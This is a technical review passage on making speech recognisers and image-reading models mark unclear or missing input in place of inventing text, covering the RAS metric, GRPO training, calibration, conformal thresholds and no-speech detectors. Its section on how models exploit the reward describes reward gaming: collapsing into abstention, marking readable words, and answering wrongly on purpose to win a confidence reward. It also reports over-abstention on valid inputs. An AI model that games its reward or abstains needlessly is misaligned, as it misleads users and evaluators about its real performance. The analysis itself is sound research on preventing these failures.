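RAS = (correct words − total cost) / words in the reference transcript

Each wrong, omitted or inserted word adds 1 to the penalty, as in word error rate. A placeholder adds α for each reference word it covers, where α is between 0 and 1. A placeholder where nothing is missing also adds α. The total is the lowest penalty among all possible alignments of the transcript with the reference, including every number of words that each placeholder might cover.

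With the value of α that Huang and colleagues chose, 0.5064, the morphine sentence scores as follows:

| Transcript | Correct words | Cost | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| take fifteen milligrams of morphine daily | 6 | 0 | 1.000 |
| take [gap] milligrams of morphine daily | 5 | 0.506 | 0.749 |
| take fifty milligrams of morphine daily | 5 | 1 | 0.667 |
| take milligrams of morphine daily | 5 | 1 | 0.667 |
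| take [gap] daily | 2 | 2.026 | −0.004 |
| [gap] | 0 | 3.038 | −0.506 |

Unlike word error rate, RAS puts the marked transcript ahead of the one with the wrong dose. The margin is small, though, and it leads to a surprisingly low break-even confidence. A guess adds 1 to the numerator if it is right and subtracts 1 if it is wrong, so on average it adds p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. A placeholder subtracts α. Guessing pays when

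2p − 1 > −α, or p > (1 − α)/2

For α = 0.5064, the break-even probability is 24.7%, so a model that maximises RAS should write "fifteen" even if it has only a 30% chance of being right about the dose.

Changing α cannot fix this. Even if marks carried no penalty, the break-even would only be 50%, because a right word gains as much as a wrong word loses. That may be acceptable for meeting minutes, but hardly for a prescription. To reach a break-even of 90%, a developer would have to raise the penalty for a wrong word as well. If that penalty is w, the break-even becomes (w − α)/(1 + w), so with α at 0.5064, w would have to be about 14.

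Huang and colleagues derived α from a listening test in which 42 participants gave 980 usable judgements. The recordings came from a medical collection and from AMI, a set of meeting recordings. For each recording, participants saw the correct transcript and two simulated outputs. One output contained recognition errors. The other replaced those errors with placeholders and also hid a few correct words to imitate an overcautious model. Participants chose the output they considered more reliable.

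The researchers then looked for the α that best predicted these choices. They assumed that if the marked transcript scores d higher than the other, the probability of choosing it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). At the fitted α, d averaged 0.046, which gives a probability of 51%. A strong preference for marks would have pushed α towards zero, so the result suggests that participants were close to evenly divided.

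That is weak support for a value that determines when a model should guess. Participants had the correct transcript in front of them, so a wrong "fifty" could not mislead them as it might mislead a nurse. They also compared marks with a mixture of errors, most of them presumably harmless. Huang and colleagues recommend fitting α separately for each use.

### Training a recogniser on the score

The researchers started from Whisper-Tiny, the smallest Whisper model, and trained it in two stages. In the first, they ran it on the training recordings and compared its output with the reference transcripts. They kept the words it got right and put placeholders wherever it had written a wrong word, inserted one or left one out. If Whisper-Tiny wrote "take fifty milligrams of morphine", but got "fifty" wrong and missed a word at the end, the new transcript would be "take [gap] milligrams of morphine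 [gap]". They then fine-tuned the model on these transcripts.

Making examples this way is easy because it needs only ordinary transcribed speech. But the placeholder then marks words that Whisper-Tiny would get wrong, even if a listener could make them out. For example, a perfectly audible drug name gets a placeholder if Whisper-Tiny misspells it. When Whisper-Tiny inserts a word that nobody said, the training transcript contains a placeholder where there should be nothing, which teaches the model to report gaps where no speech is missing.

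The second stage uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. For each recording, the model writes eight transcripts, choosing words with some randomness. The software computes the RAS of each, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the tokens of above-average transcripts more likely and those of below-average ones less likely. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point.

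Suppose that in a group of four transcripts of the morphine sentence, one has "fifteen", two have a placeholder and one has "fifty". Their scores are 1, 0.749, 0.749 and 0.667, which GRPO converts to advantages of +1.67, −0.34, −0.34 and −0.99. Training therefore pushes the model towards "fifteen" and slightly away from the placeholder. If instead two transcripts have a placeholder and two have "fifty", each placeholder gets +1 and each "fifty" gets −1. The model therefore learns to guess a word if it sometimes gets it right, and to use the placeholder only if it never does.

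Huang and colleagues tested the result on audiobooks and on recordings in which speakers switch between Mandarin and English:

| System | RAS, audiobooks | RAS, Mandarin–English |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Tiny | 0.860 | −0.109 |
| Whisper-Tiny, low-confidence words replaced by placeholders | 0.865 | −0.065 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.870 | 0.405 |
| After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.881 | 0.479 |
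| Whisper-Tiny, all errors replaced using the reference | 0.903 | 0.377 |

The trained model's gain over Whisper-Tiny on audiobooks is small, partly because Whisper-Tiny already gets 94% of the words right. The gain grows with noise, from 0.021 on clean recordings to 0.266 when the researchers added white noise as powerful as the speech, though they had trained the model on the same kind of noise.

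Most of the large gain on Mandarin–English speech has little to do with marks. The trained model scored higher than Whisper-Tiny would have if its errors had all been perfectly marked, which is possible only if the trained model also recognised more words. Its share of correct words rose from 59% to 74%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the training transcripts, which still contain thousands of correctly recognised words from the same collection of recordings. The comparison with the confidence threshold is unfair because the thresholded model had no such training. A fairer comparison would be to fine-tune Whisper-Tiny on the ordinary transcripts and then apply a threshold.

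Reinforcement learning also seems to have made the model less cautious. The penalty is 0.51 for a marked word and 1 for a wrong or omitted one. After fine-tuning alone, the model missed 34.8% of the Mandarin–English words, with an average penalty of 0.247 per reference word, or 0.71 per missed word. After reinforcement learning, it missed only 26.1%, but the penalty rose to 0.294 per reference word, or 1.13 per missed word. An average above 1 per missed word means the model was also inserting words or placeholders that matched nothing in the reference. On audiobooks, the penalty per missed word rose from 0.80 to 0.91.

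Huang and colleagues explain that the model gained more from the extra words it got right than it lost on those it got wrong. This is to be expected from a reward with a break-even of 25%. The higher score shows only that the model does better under this particular reward, and a hospital might well prefer the more cautious version from the first stage. The published scores also don't show how many readable words either version marked as gaps.

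### Single letters on damaged documents

The missing input can also be as small as two digits of a total, hidden by a thumb in a photo of a receipt. The KIE-HVQA benchmark, built by He and colleagues, covers such cases with 400 test questions about receipts, invoices, identity cards and similar documents. They blurred or covered parts of the answers and sorted the characters into three classes. A model should copy clear characters and replace unrecognisable ones with spaces. It should also copy partly obscured characters that a person could still recognise, but report them as unclear.

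In their "Beautiful" example, the "ti" is hidden and the "e" is partly covered. The model should list six clear letters and one unclear letter, and give "Beau ful" as its final reading. The reward compares each of these three parts with the correct version, using

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

where the edit distance is the number of characters one would have to change, add or remove. It adds the three similarities with different weights, then reduces the total if the model has miscounted the characters in each class.

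If the model writes "Beautiful" in full, it loses points, even though no other English word fits. Its final reading differs from "Beau ful" by two edits, for a similarity of 7/9, or 0.78. The main difference from RAS is that He and colleagues reward only what remains visible, while Huang and colleagues reward the word that was spoken, however the model arrived at it. Rewarding only visible text penalizes a restoration that any reader could make, but it also removes the incentive to invent digits in an account number.

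The model's confidence therefore has to reflect mainly whether the character counts as recognisable, and only then whether the model has read it correctly. Suppose the model reads recognisable characters correctly 90% of the time, and consider only the final reading. Writing the character is then better than marking it if the chance that it counts as recognisable is above 1/1.9, or about 53%. Which characters count as recognisable depends on the people or software that labelled the training data. To judge which damaged characters were still visible, He and colleagues used several AI models, including GPT and Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

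The researchers again trained in two stages, first fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples in which another model reasons about which characters are legible, then applying GRPO with the reward described above. The final model scored 58.05 on the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the other models, scored 35.03, and GPT-4o scored 30.21. Fine-tuning alone raised the score to 52.20, so reinforcement learning contributed about 6 of the 28 points by which the final model beat GPT-4o.

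Those 28 points overstate the difference in reading ability. The other models had no training on this task or its unusual answer format, and newer models have replaced all of them. GPT-4o scored only 22.78 on the clear characters, although it does well on ordinary documents, so it presumably had more trouble sorting characters into classes than seeing them. The scores are also averages of text similarity, so 58.05 does not mean 58% of the answers were free of invented text.

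The results table also appears to contain a copying error. The rows for the 8- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL are identical in all 16 columns, and two sizes of another model, InternVL3, have the same scores on identity cards. It is therefore unclear how well the original 7-billion-parameter model did and how much training improved it. The comparison between fine-tuning alone and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning does not depend on those rows.

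The most useful result for reward design comes from a test that left out parts of the reward. Rewarding only the clear characters improved the model's reading of them but lowered its score on unclear characters to 44.15, from 57.25 before reinforcement learning. With all three parts of the reward, the score on unclear characters was 61.34. The full reward did not noticeably harm ordinary reading, since the model's scores on three standard sets of document and scene-text questions stayed within two points of the original's, out of 200.

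### How models exploit the reward

If a mark is worth more than a wrong word, a model might mark everything. RAS gives it little incentive to do so, since a transcript consisting of one placeholder scores −0.506, while even Whisper-Tiny's poor transcripts of Mandarin–English speech averaged −0.109. Higher penalties for wrong words strengthen the incentive. With a penalty of 9, a recogniser that gets 85% of words right scores 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5 per word if it writes them all, and 0 if it marks them all. The best strategy is to mark only the words on which its confidence is below 90%, but the model may not learn this in training.

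*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains that when answering everything loses points on average, training makes the model less likely to answer anything, including questions it would get right. Each adjustment to its tendency to answer is multiplied by q(1 − q), where q is the current probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and about 0.001 at q = 0.001. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model shrinks by the same factor, so a model that has nearly stopped answering has almost nothing pulling it back.

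They confirmed this on trivia questions with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. On questions the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the rewards for the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. A larger model's probability of answering fell as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

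GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose seven of eight attempts abstain and one gives a wrong answer. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65, whether the penalty is 9 or 1. A right answer in its place would get +2.65. When answers are this rare, the break-even probability of being right is therefore 50% whatever the penalty. The effect would probably be weaker in a long transcript, because the eight versions differ in many words at once.

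It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *KARL* (2026) reports that models fell into an "abstention trap" with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Early in training, many groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always scored higher. Yet *TIAR* (2026) cites earlier work in which such three-level rewards reduced hallucination. Che and colleagues accept that result and suggest that the training questions in the successful cases were easy enough for answering to score higher than abstaining on average. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without much loss, particularly in larger models. These findings suggest training a recogniser on plenty of clear speech and starting with a low penalty.

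A less obvious exploit is to mark difficult words that the model could have transcribed. Suppose a recording contains 100 surnames and the model has an 85% chance of getting each one right. With a break-even of 90%, it should mark all of them, which avoids about 15 errors but loses about 85 correct names. The training has worked as intended, but the transcript is left with no surnames. Names, doses and reference numbers are especially vulnerable because they are hard to infer from context. They are also a small share of all words, so losing them barely affects an average score.

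One remedy is to make the reward for a mark depend on how hard the input is. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this for AI systems that search for answers. Before training, the researchers estimate how often the model gets each question right. The reward for abstaining is one minus that estimate, so abstaining is rewarded very little on questions the model usually gets right. The reward is adjusted further if the model abstains too often across a batch. In transcription, the estimate could come from repeated attempts at the same word, or from whether human listeners could make it out. Using human listeners would stop a weak recogniser from getting full credit for marking words that are clear to people.

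Another remedy is to check the output against the sound. *Grounded in Sound* (2026) trains a speech recogniser by reinforcement learning with an acoustic judge, a separate model that stays unchanged during training. The researchers tested the recogniser on artificial noise with the rhythm, loudness and overall pitch range of speech but no recoverable words. Raising the judge's weight from 0 to 0.6 reduced invented words per clip from 1.88 to 1.47 in one set of meeting recordings and from 1.55 to 1.37 in another. With or without the judge, the recogniser wrote far less on this noise than on real speech, so it was not just reacting to loudness. The version trained with the judge still invented more than one word per clip.

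Che and colleagues leave abstention out of training. Their model always answers and reports its confidence, and a threshold applied afterwards determines which answers to withhold. The reward for the confidence report is 1 − (y − c)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. By itself, this reward can favor deliberately wrong answers. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average by reporting 30% confidence, but it can earn 1 by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting zero confidence. Che and colleagues remove this incentive by adding 2 points for each right answer.

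With this reward, the share of questions that the small model answered after thresholding rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A recogniser built this way would write its best guess for every word with a confidence, and later software would replace the doubtful words with marks. A hospital and a podcast producer could then use the same model with different thresholds.

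## Using confidence scores and separate detectors to place the marks

Retraining may be unnecessary if the model already gives some sign that it is guessing. The simplest sign is a low probability for a word, but in tests by Huang and colleagues, replacing low-probability words with placeholders barely raised Whisper-Tiny's score. Other signals work much better, particularly for deciding whether a clip contains any speech.

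### What a confidence score should mean

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of the words with a confidence of 80%, about 80% should be correct. Here are made-up results for a recogniser that wrote 1,000 words:

| Average confidence | Words | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 800 | 776 | 97% |
| 85% | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| 60% | 50 | 25 | 50% |
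| 30% | 30 | 15 | 50% |

The recogniser is overconfident in the first three rows and underconfident in the last. The *expected calibration error*, the average difference between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of words, is 3.1 percentage points. The *maximum calibration error*, the largest difference in any row, is 20 points. The maximum is more informative for placing gap marks because doubtful words are few and have little effect on the average.

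Real recognisers show the same pattern. In *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, Jia and Van hamme (2026) measured an expected error of 1.67% and a maximum of 17.91% for the word probabilities of a recogniser trained on audiobooks. They attribute part of this to beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts and picks the one with the highest total score at the end. The chosen transcript may contain a token that was only the second most likely at its own step, and such a token cannot have a probability above 50%, even if the rest of the sentence makes it almost certain.

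The paper's remedy is a separate network with only about 400 parameters. It estimates whether a word is right from the word's score and rank, the scores of the text before and after it, and the number of tokens it contains. The network reduced the expected error to 0.35% and the maximum error to 8.17%.

Good calibration on one kind of speech may not hold for another. *Earlybird* (2026) describes a recogniser that outputs words before the speaker has finished saying them. When its confidence was at least 90%, it was right 91–96% of the time. But its expected calibration error rose from 3.7–5.5 points on familiar kinds of speech to 8.8 points on a set of spoken commands unlike its training data.

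### Turning a score into a mark

With a calibrated score, two thresholds are enough to choose between plain text, a marked reading and a gap. Suppose that a right word earns 1 point, a wrong word costs 9 and a gap earns nothing. A reading in parentheses earns 0.8 if it is right, since the reader still has to check it, and costs only 1 if it is wrong, since the reader had a warning. If p is the probability that the word is right, plain text is better than parentheses when

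p − 9(1 − p) > 0.8p − (1 − p), or p > 0.976

and parentheses are better than a gap when

0.8p − (1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.556

| Confidence in "fifteen" | Transcript |
|---|---|
| 99% | take fifteen milligrams of morphine daily |
| 80% | take (fifteen) milligrams of morphine daily |
| 30% | take [inaudible] milligrams of morphine daily |

If the scores are poorly calibrated, developers can still set thresholds by checking how often the model was right at each score. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold on one set of documents and testing it once on another. It also recommends reporting coverage (the share of outputs the system accepts) together with the error rate among accepted outputs.

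In the made-up table, accepting only the first row gives 80% coverage with 3% errors. Adding the second row raises coverage to 92% and errors to 5.9%, and adding the third raises them to 97% and 8.1%. A developer who wants at most 5% errors would therefore set the threshold above 85%. The error rate alone can mislead, because a system can keep it low by accepting only the easiest words.

### How well word scores find errors

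In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (2025), Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues trained a copy of Whisper to give each word in Whisper's transcripts a confidence score. They replaced the decoder's last layer, which normally scores every token in the vocabulary, with one that outputs a single number between 0 and 1. The copy receives the audio and a finished transcript, and its output at the last token of each word is the score for that word. The training data was about 1,700 hours of volunteers reading sentences aloud, with each word in Whisper-large's transcripts labeled right or wrong.

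The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct word scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 50% is chance. The comparison network has 96 million parameters and uses Whisper's probabilities and internal vectors.

| Source of confidence | Volunteers' readings | Clear audiobooks | Dinner parties | Italian audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper's own probabilities | 86.2% | 78.3% | 69.4% | 72.8% |
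| Comparison network | 88.4% | 79.9% | 73.2% | 70.5% |
| Fine-tuned Whisper-tiny | 89.7% | 88.7% | 86.5% | 68.2% |
| Fine-tuned Whisper-large | 94.4% | 92.2% | 89.8% | 85.1% |

The large version did best on all nine test sets. It also beat the built-in confidence scores of another company's recogniser, though it had no training on that system's output. It requires a second pass through a model as big as the recogniser. These figures measure only how well the scores rank words, but ranking is the harder part. If words with a score of 85% are right 75% of the time, software can relabel the score as 75%, but relabelling can't separate right words from wrong ones that have the same score.

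The confidence scores that speech services supplied in 2025 were much less useful. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) ran 90 English recordings through nine recognisers, including Whisper and services from Google and Amazon, and flagged every word that scored below a threshold as a possible error. Even with the best threshold for each transcript, which nobody could know in advance, only 41–55% of the flagged words were wrong, and only 36–64% of the wrong words were flagged. The average best threshold ranged from 0.55 for one service to 0.94 for another, and Whisper's best threshold varied widely between transcripts.

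At Whisper's average rates, a transcript with 50 wrong words would get about 56 flags, 27 on wrong words and 29 on correct ones. Replacing every flagged word with "[inaudible]" would delete more correct words than wrong ones. Putting the flagged words in parentheses would at least keep them.

But such warnings may not help readers much. Kuhn and colleagues asked 36 native German speakers to correct three Whisper transcripts while listening to the audio. The participants removed 47% of the errors when no words were underlined, 48% when the software underlined about 4% of the words, and 45% when it underlined 13–21%. None of these differences was statistically significant. However, the participants could not replay the audio, and a warning is probably more useful to someone who can.

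Word scores also can't flag omissions, because a word the model leaves out has no score. Both Kuhn and colleagues and Jia and Van hamme excluded omissions from their tests for this reason. If a model dropped the "not" from "you should not take aspirin", a confidence threshold would not catch the error.

### What statistical guarantees assume

A company that processes receipts may want a guarantee that at most 10% of the values its software accepts are wrong. Conformal methods use errors on past examples to set a threshold that supports such a guarantee. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) applies a conformal method to financial documents. It combines an image model's stated confidence, the output of conventional text-reading software and the page's similarity to earlier layouts into one probability. A conformal rule then determines which values a person has to check.

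Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, tested how such promises hold up on 13,859 values that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from 800 receipts. The model worked from text that other software had already read, so this is a test of extraction more than of reading images. The simplest rule uses the lowest threshold t for which

(1 + wrong values above t) / (1 + all values above t) ≤ 10%

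If 500 past values are above the threshold, the rule allows 49 errors. It keeps the average error rate at or below 10% if the past and new values are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the statistics. Values from the same receipt don't meet this condition, because one faded receipt can cause a dozen errors. Gurram estimates that this cuts the effective size of the past data by about half. A new scanner or an unfamiliar receipt design would also break the assumption.

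Choosing the threshold on the same data used to train the confidence model lets more errors through. Gurram did this with a flexible model on an earlier set of 6,901 values, using the same receipts for both steps. The error rate among accepted values was 12.7%, and it exceeded the 10% limit in 38 of 40 random divisions of the data. Using separate receipts for the two steps lowered the error rate to 9.2%.

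On the full set, the corrected procedure accepted 31.8% of the values with an average error rate of 9.6%. Its error rate still exceeded the limit in nearly half of the divisions, because the procedure controls only the average error rate. A stricter rule treats each receipt as one unit and has to meet the limit with high probability instead of on average. It accepted only 6.0% of the values.

Some of this caution is unavoidable. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that if a share μ of all outputs is wrong, and at most a share α of the accepted ones may be, the system must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all outputs. Gurram's automatic labels marked 51% of the values as wrong. To keep errors to 10% of the accepted values, even a system with a perfect confidence score would have to withhold 45.6% of all values. But when people checked a sample of the accepted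 values, they found only 1.3% wrong, because the automatic labels had often counted correct values as errors. More accurate labels would probably have let the system accept more.

For documents, a gap mark should depend on the model's confidence in what it sees, since a single overall score would also reflect its confidence in its reasoning. A model may read an invoice correctly and then add it up wrongly, or reason soundly from a misread digit. *VL-Calibration* (2026) separates these two kinds of confidence. Among answers with a visual confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, confidence in the reasoning ranged from 0.1 to 1.0.

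*Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for models that expose no scores. The model rereads geometrically altered versions of the same image, and the software releases the text only if the readings agree. This reduced errors in the released text, including the worst ones. The method should work best on guesses that change between readings. If a model wrote the same stock phrase for every version of a blank page, the readings would agree and the software would release the phrase.

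### Signals already inside Whisper

Detecting whether a clip contains speech is easier than judging whether each word is right, and Whisper's internal vectors already contain most of the information needed. Borodin and colleagues ran Whisper small on 630 clips without speech and 430 with speech. Most of the speech had added noise, overlapping speakers or altered speed. The unmodified model wrote words for 96.2% of the clips without speech. Yet a linear classifier could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly using the model's internal vectors, from the first decoder layer onward.

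*Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) found the same in Whisper large-v3, with perfect separation from layer 10 to layer 28. Whisper had transcribed most of the study's clips without speech as coherent words. In both studies, however, the speech and the other sounds came largely from different collections, so the classifiers may partly have learned to tell the collections apart.

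The model writes words anyway because it gives another token a higher probability than the end token. Borodin and colleagues found that in transcripts Whisper small had invented, the end token's logit at the first position was on average 7.8 below that of the leading alternative. A gap of 7.8 makes the alternative about 2,400 times (e^7.8) as probable.

The simplest correction is to add a constant b to the end token's logit, which multiplies its odds against every other token by e^b, or about 148 when b = 5. With that setting, a clip where the end token trailed by 4 now gets an empty transcript, but a clip where it trailed by 7.8 still gets words. In the test, this constant reduced the share of non-speech clips with words to 24.3%, but it also emptied the transcripts of 7.4% of the speech clips.

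A constant treats every clip alike, however much the internal vectors differ. Retraining the end token's *output row* can make use of those differences. Whisper calculates a token's logit as

z = w · h

where h is the internal vector at the current position and w is the row of weights belonging to that token. In Whisper small, each row has 768 numbers. Borodin and colleagues trained only the end token's row, on equal numbers of blank and spoken clips, so that its logit would rise when h indicated that nobody was speaking. They averaged the loss within each clip first, because a blank clip has one token to predict and a spoken one about forty.

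With the retrained row, the model almost stopped inventing text, but it also returned empty transcripts for two thirds of the speech clips. The spoken training clips were all clear audiobook readings, and accuracy on similar readings did not change. Retraining may therefore have led the model to mark anything unlike a clear reading as blank. The researchers also tried adding the direction found by a linear classifier to the existing row, and the model then returned empty transcripts for about a third of the speech clips.

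They compared these edits with three detectors that decide whether to keep a clip's transcript. For each detector, they chose the threshold that left the least invented text while rejecting no more than 10% of the speech clips:

| Method, on Whisper small | Non-speech clips with words | Speech clips emptied or rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| Constant of 5 added to the end token | 24.3% | 7.4% |
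| Retrained output row | 0.2% | 67.7% |
| Classifier's direction added to the row | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| Whisper's no-speech score | 4.3% | 10% or less |
| Voice activity detector | 1.3% | 10% or less |
| Classifier on internal vectors | 0.0% | 10% or less |

The detectors did far better than the edits. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers set the thresholds on the same clips they tested and did not run the detectors on the new clips they later used for a cost index. A 10% limit would be too loose for many uses because it allows the software to discard 43 of the 430 speech clips.

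The no-speech score did surprisingly well, given how often Whisper's software fails to discard invented text. The problem may lie more in the default rule than in the score. The rule discards text only when the score is above 0.6 and the average probability of the written tokens is low, and for invented text that probability often isn't low. Developers could start by using the score alone, with a threshold tuned on their own recordings.

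When Borodin and colleagues used the gap between the scores of the end token and its leading rival as a detector, words remained on 89.8% of the non-speech clips within the same 10% limit. Adding a constant to the end token's score left words on only 24.3%. This difference is hard to explain, because the two methods should be equivalent at the first position. Perhaps the constant also worked at later positions, by stopping some transcripts after a punctuation mark.

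### The same constant on other recognisers

The amount of speech lost by using a constant depends heavily on the recogniser. Borodin and colleagues tested this approach on NVIDIA's Canary-1B and on OWSM v3.1, an open Whisper-style model, using 150 clips without speech and 60 with speech.

| Recogniser | Constant | Non-speech clips with words | Word error rate on speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary-1B | 0 | 79.3% | 7.02% |
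| Canary-1B | 8 | 0.0% | 6.94% |
| OWSM v3.1 | 0 | 90.7% | 8.19% |
| OWSM v3.1 | 8 | 16.7% | 9.43% |
| OWSM v3.1 | 9 | 4.7% | 12.79% |
| OWSM v3.1 | 10 | 1.3% | 20.91% |
| OWSM v3.1 | 11 | 0.0% | 48.76% |

Adding the constant to the end token's score removed all the invented text on Canary without reducing accuracy. On OWSM, removing nearly all of it more than doubled the error rate. In both models, the end token's score at the first position distinguished speech from non-speech almost perfectly, so OWSM's extra errors probably arose later in the transcript, where the raised score cut sentences short. Adding the constant only at the first position might avoid these errors, but the published results don't include that test.

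Another option is to choose a recogniser that rarely outputs text when no one is speaking. Some designs move through the audio in short steps and can output a "blank" at each one, so they can output no text for a stretch of audio without ending the transcript. One such model, a Conformer transducer, output letters for 1.9% of the 630 non-speech clips, compared with 77.0% for Whisper large-v3. It was also slightly more accurate on clear audiobook readings, though we can infer little from this about how it would handle harder speech.

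### Cutting long recordings at the silences

In a long recording, the model has to stop writing during a pause and start again afterwards. Borodin and colleagues tested Whisper turbo on 40 recordings that mixed speech with 38.7 minutes of gaps:

| Method | Invented words per minute of gap | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 62.0 | 7.4% |
| Retrained output row | 27.6 | 21.1% |
| Detector mutes the gaps | 81.2 | 16.0% |
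| Detector cuts out the speech | 4.7 | 4.5% |

The two ways of using the voice activity detector gave opposite results. Replacing the gaps with digital silence made the results worse, because the model still had to transcribe fixed stretches of audio that contained the silence. Extracting each stretch of speech and transcribing it separately meant that the model rarely received a gap, and it reduced the share of spoken words that the model left out from 2.5% to 0.3%. Retraining the model raised that share to 14.5%.

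### Checking a picture before answering

Image models can use a similar check. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) built a detector that decides whether a picture fits a question before the software releases an answer. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and its matching text vectors pointing in similar directions.

CLIP's image network divides the picture into patches and processes them through a series of layers. At each layer, the detector finds the ten patches that best match the question and averages their similarity to it. If the picture is relevant, this average should climb in the later layers as the network picks out the objects in question. The final score is

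0.50 × final similarity + 0.25 × late-layer average + 0.15 × rise from early to late layers + 0.10 × slope

where the final similarity compares the whole picture with the question. If the score is too low, the software declines without running the image model at all.

Miah and colleagues tested the detector on 19,004 question-picture pairs, split equally among those with the right picture, a wrong picture of the same kind, a wrong picture of another kind, and a black picture. Without the detector, 14 image models gave mirages in 57.3% to 75.0% of all cases. The maximum possible was 75%, because a quarter of the pictures were right. The detector let through a wrong or black picture in 7.5% of all cases, which is 10% of the wrong and black pictures.

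The detector correctly classified the picture as right, wrong or blank in 83.5% of cases. Errors other than mirages made up 9.0% of cases. The detector almost never missed a blank picture, so most of these errors must be right pictures that it rejected. If all of them were, it rejected 36% of the valid questions.

Miah and colleagues also combined the CLIP score with a check for blank images, an estimate of the type of picture and the image model's assessment of whether the picture fitted. The combination reduced the mirage rate to 5.9–7.2% and classified 84.5–88.4% of cases correctly. The procedure took only 6% longer than running the image model alone.

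The layer-by-layer measurements may not be worth the extra work. The final similarity alone separated right pictures from wrong ones slightly better than the combined score did (0.824 against 0.814, where 0.5 is chance). SigLIP, a newer network, did better still with the same simple comparison. On one set of chest X-rays, the combined score could not distinguish the right patient's X-ray from someone else's. Asking the image model for eleven answers and measuring how much they varied also worked poorly (0.606), presumably because a model can invent the same answer every time.

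### Detector or training?

Ahmed and colleagues compared such detectors, or gates, with TIDE on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One gate used SigLIP's similarity score, and another used a classifier on the image model's internal vectors. Their accuracy figures come from a different judge than the TIDE figures given earlier, so they can be compared only with each other.

| Method | Mirage rate | False abstention | Accuracy on the right image |
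|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.7% | 1.6% | 55.2% |
| SigLIP gate | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% |
| Internal-vector gate | 5.4% | 38.2% | 40.2% |
| TIDE | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% |

The gates matched TIDE on mirages but lost more correct answers. A gate can only withhold the original model's answers, so it can lose a correct answer whenever it rejects a valid question, and it can never correct a wrong one. But part of TIDE's advantage comes from its training on right pictures, which the model behind the gates did not have. A fairer test would put a gate on a model with that training, although training on right pictures alone also made mirages far more common.

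Gates did less well on other models than on Qwen, which had the lowest mirage rate of the ten original models. A gate does not remove what the original model invents about pictures the gate accepts. At equal rates of false abstention, TIDE had clearly fewer mirages than the SigLIP gate in 9 of 13 comparisons, and the gate had fewer in one.

Simple instructions worked poorly compared with either method. Telling the original Qwen model to abstain when appropriate gave a mirage rate of 7.0% and a false abstention rate of 38.0%. Asking it to decide first whether the picture fitted the question reduced the mirage rate to 0.8%, but the model then declined 71.4% of the valid questions.

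### Gaps that a detector cannot place

A detector is the sensible first choice for silent clips, pauses in long recordings and blank images. It takes little compute, it doesn't affect the recogniser's accuracy except on any speech it rejects, and developers can change its threshold without retraining.

A voice activity detector helps much less when someone is speaking but the words are unclear. It can detect speech between the tenth and twelfth seconds, but not whether anyone could make out the words. If it mistakes a drowned-out remark for noise, the transcript shows nothing there. Borodin and colleagues did not test cases where a model invents text in the middle of real speech, and they note that stopping the whole transcript can make such cases worse.

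Software could combine a speech detector with word confidence scores. If the detector finds two seconds of speech where the transcript has no words, the software could insert "[inaudible]", which would catch some of the omissions that word scores miss. If there are words but their confidence is low, it could put them in parentheses. Both signals fail when the model confidently writes a likely word in place of an unclear one, and only training of the kind that Huang and colleagues tried addresses that problem directly.

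Training or editing the weights also helps when a developer controls the model file but not the software that runs it. Many programs load a model, pass it audio and return plain text, with no place to set a threshold or add a detector. A retrained output row still works in these programs because it is part of the model file, as long as the program allows an empty transcript. But its balance between invented and lost text is then fixed. Borodin and colleagues advise recalibrating after any change in recording conditions, language or the way software divides the audio, and people who only run the finished program cannot do this.

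## Measuring invented text and lost text together

A recogniser that never writes a word makes no mistakes on silence, so a test that counts only invented text will give a useless model a perfect score. Word error rate on clear readings can be just as misleading, and Borodin and colleagues warn against using it to choose among saved versions of a model. One version that had stopped inventing text over noise also returned nothing for 62 of 100 clips of spontaneous speech, a failure that clear readings would not have revealed.

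### What a test has to report

At a minimum, developers should report how often the model writes something when the input is empty, how often it abstains on readable input, and how accurate its text is when it writes. They should also show how these figures change as they move the threshold for abstaining. For partly readable input, a score such as RAS can combine wrong words and gap marks, but developers still need the separate figures to see which kind of error changed.

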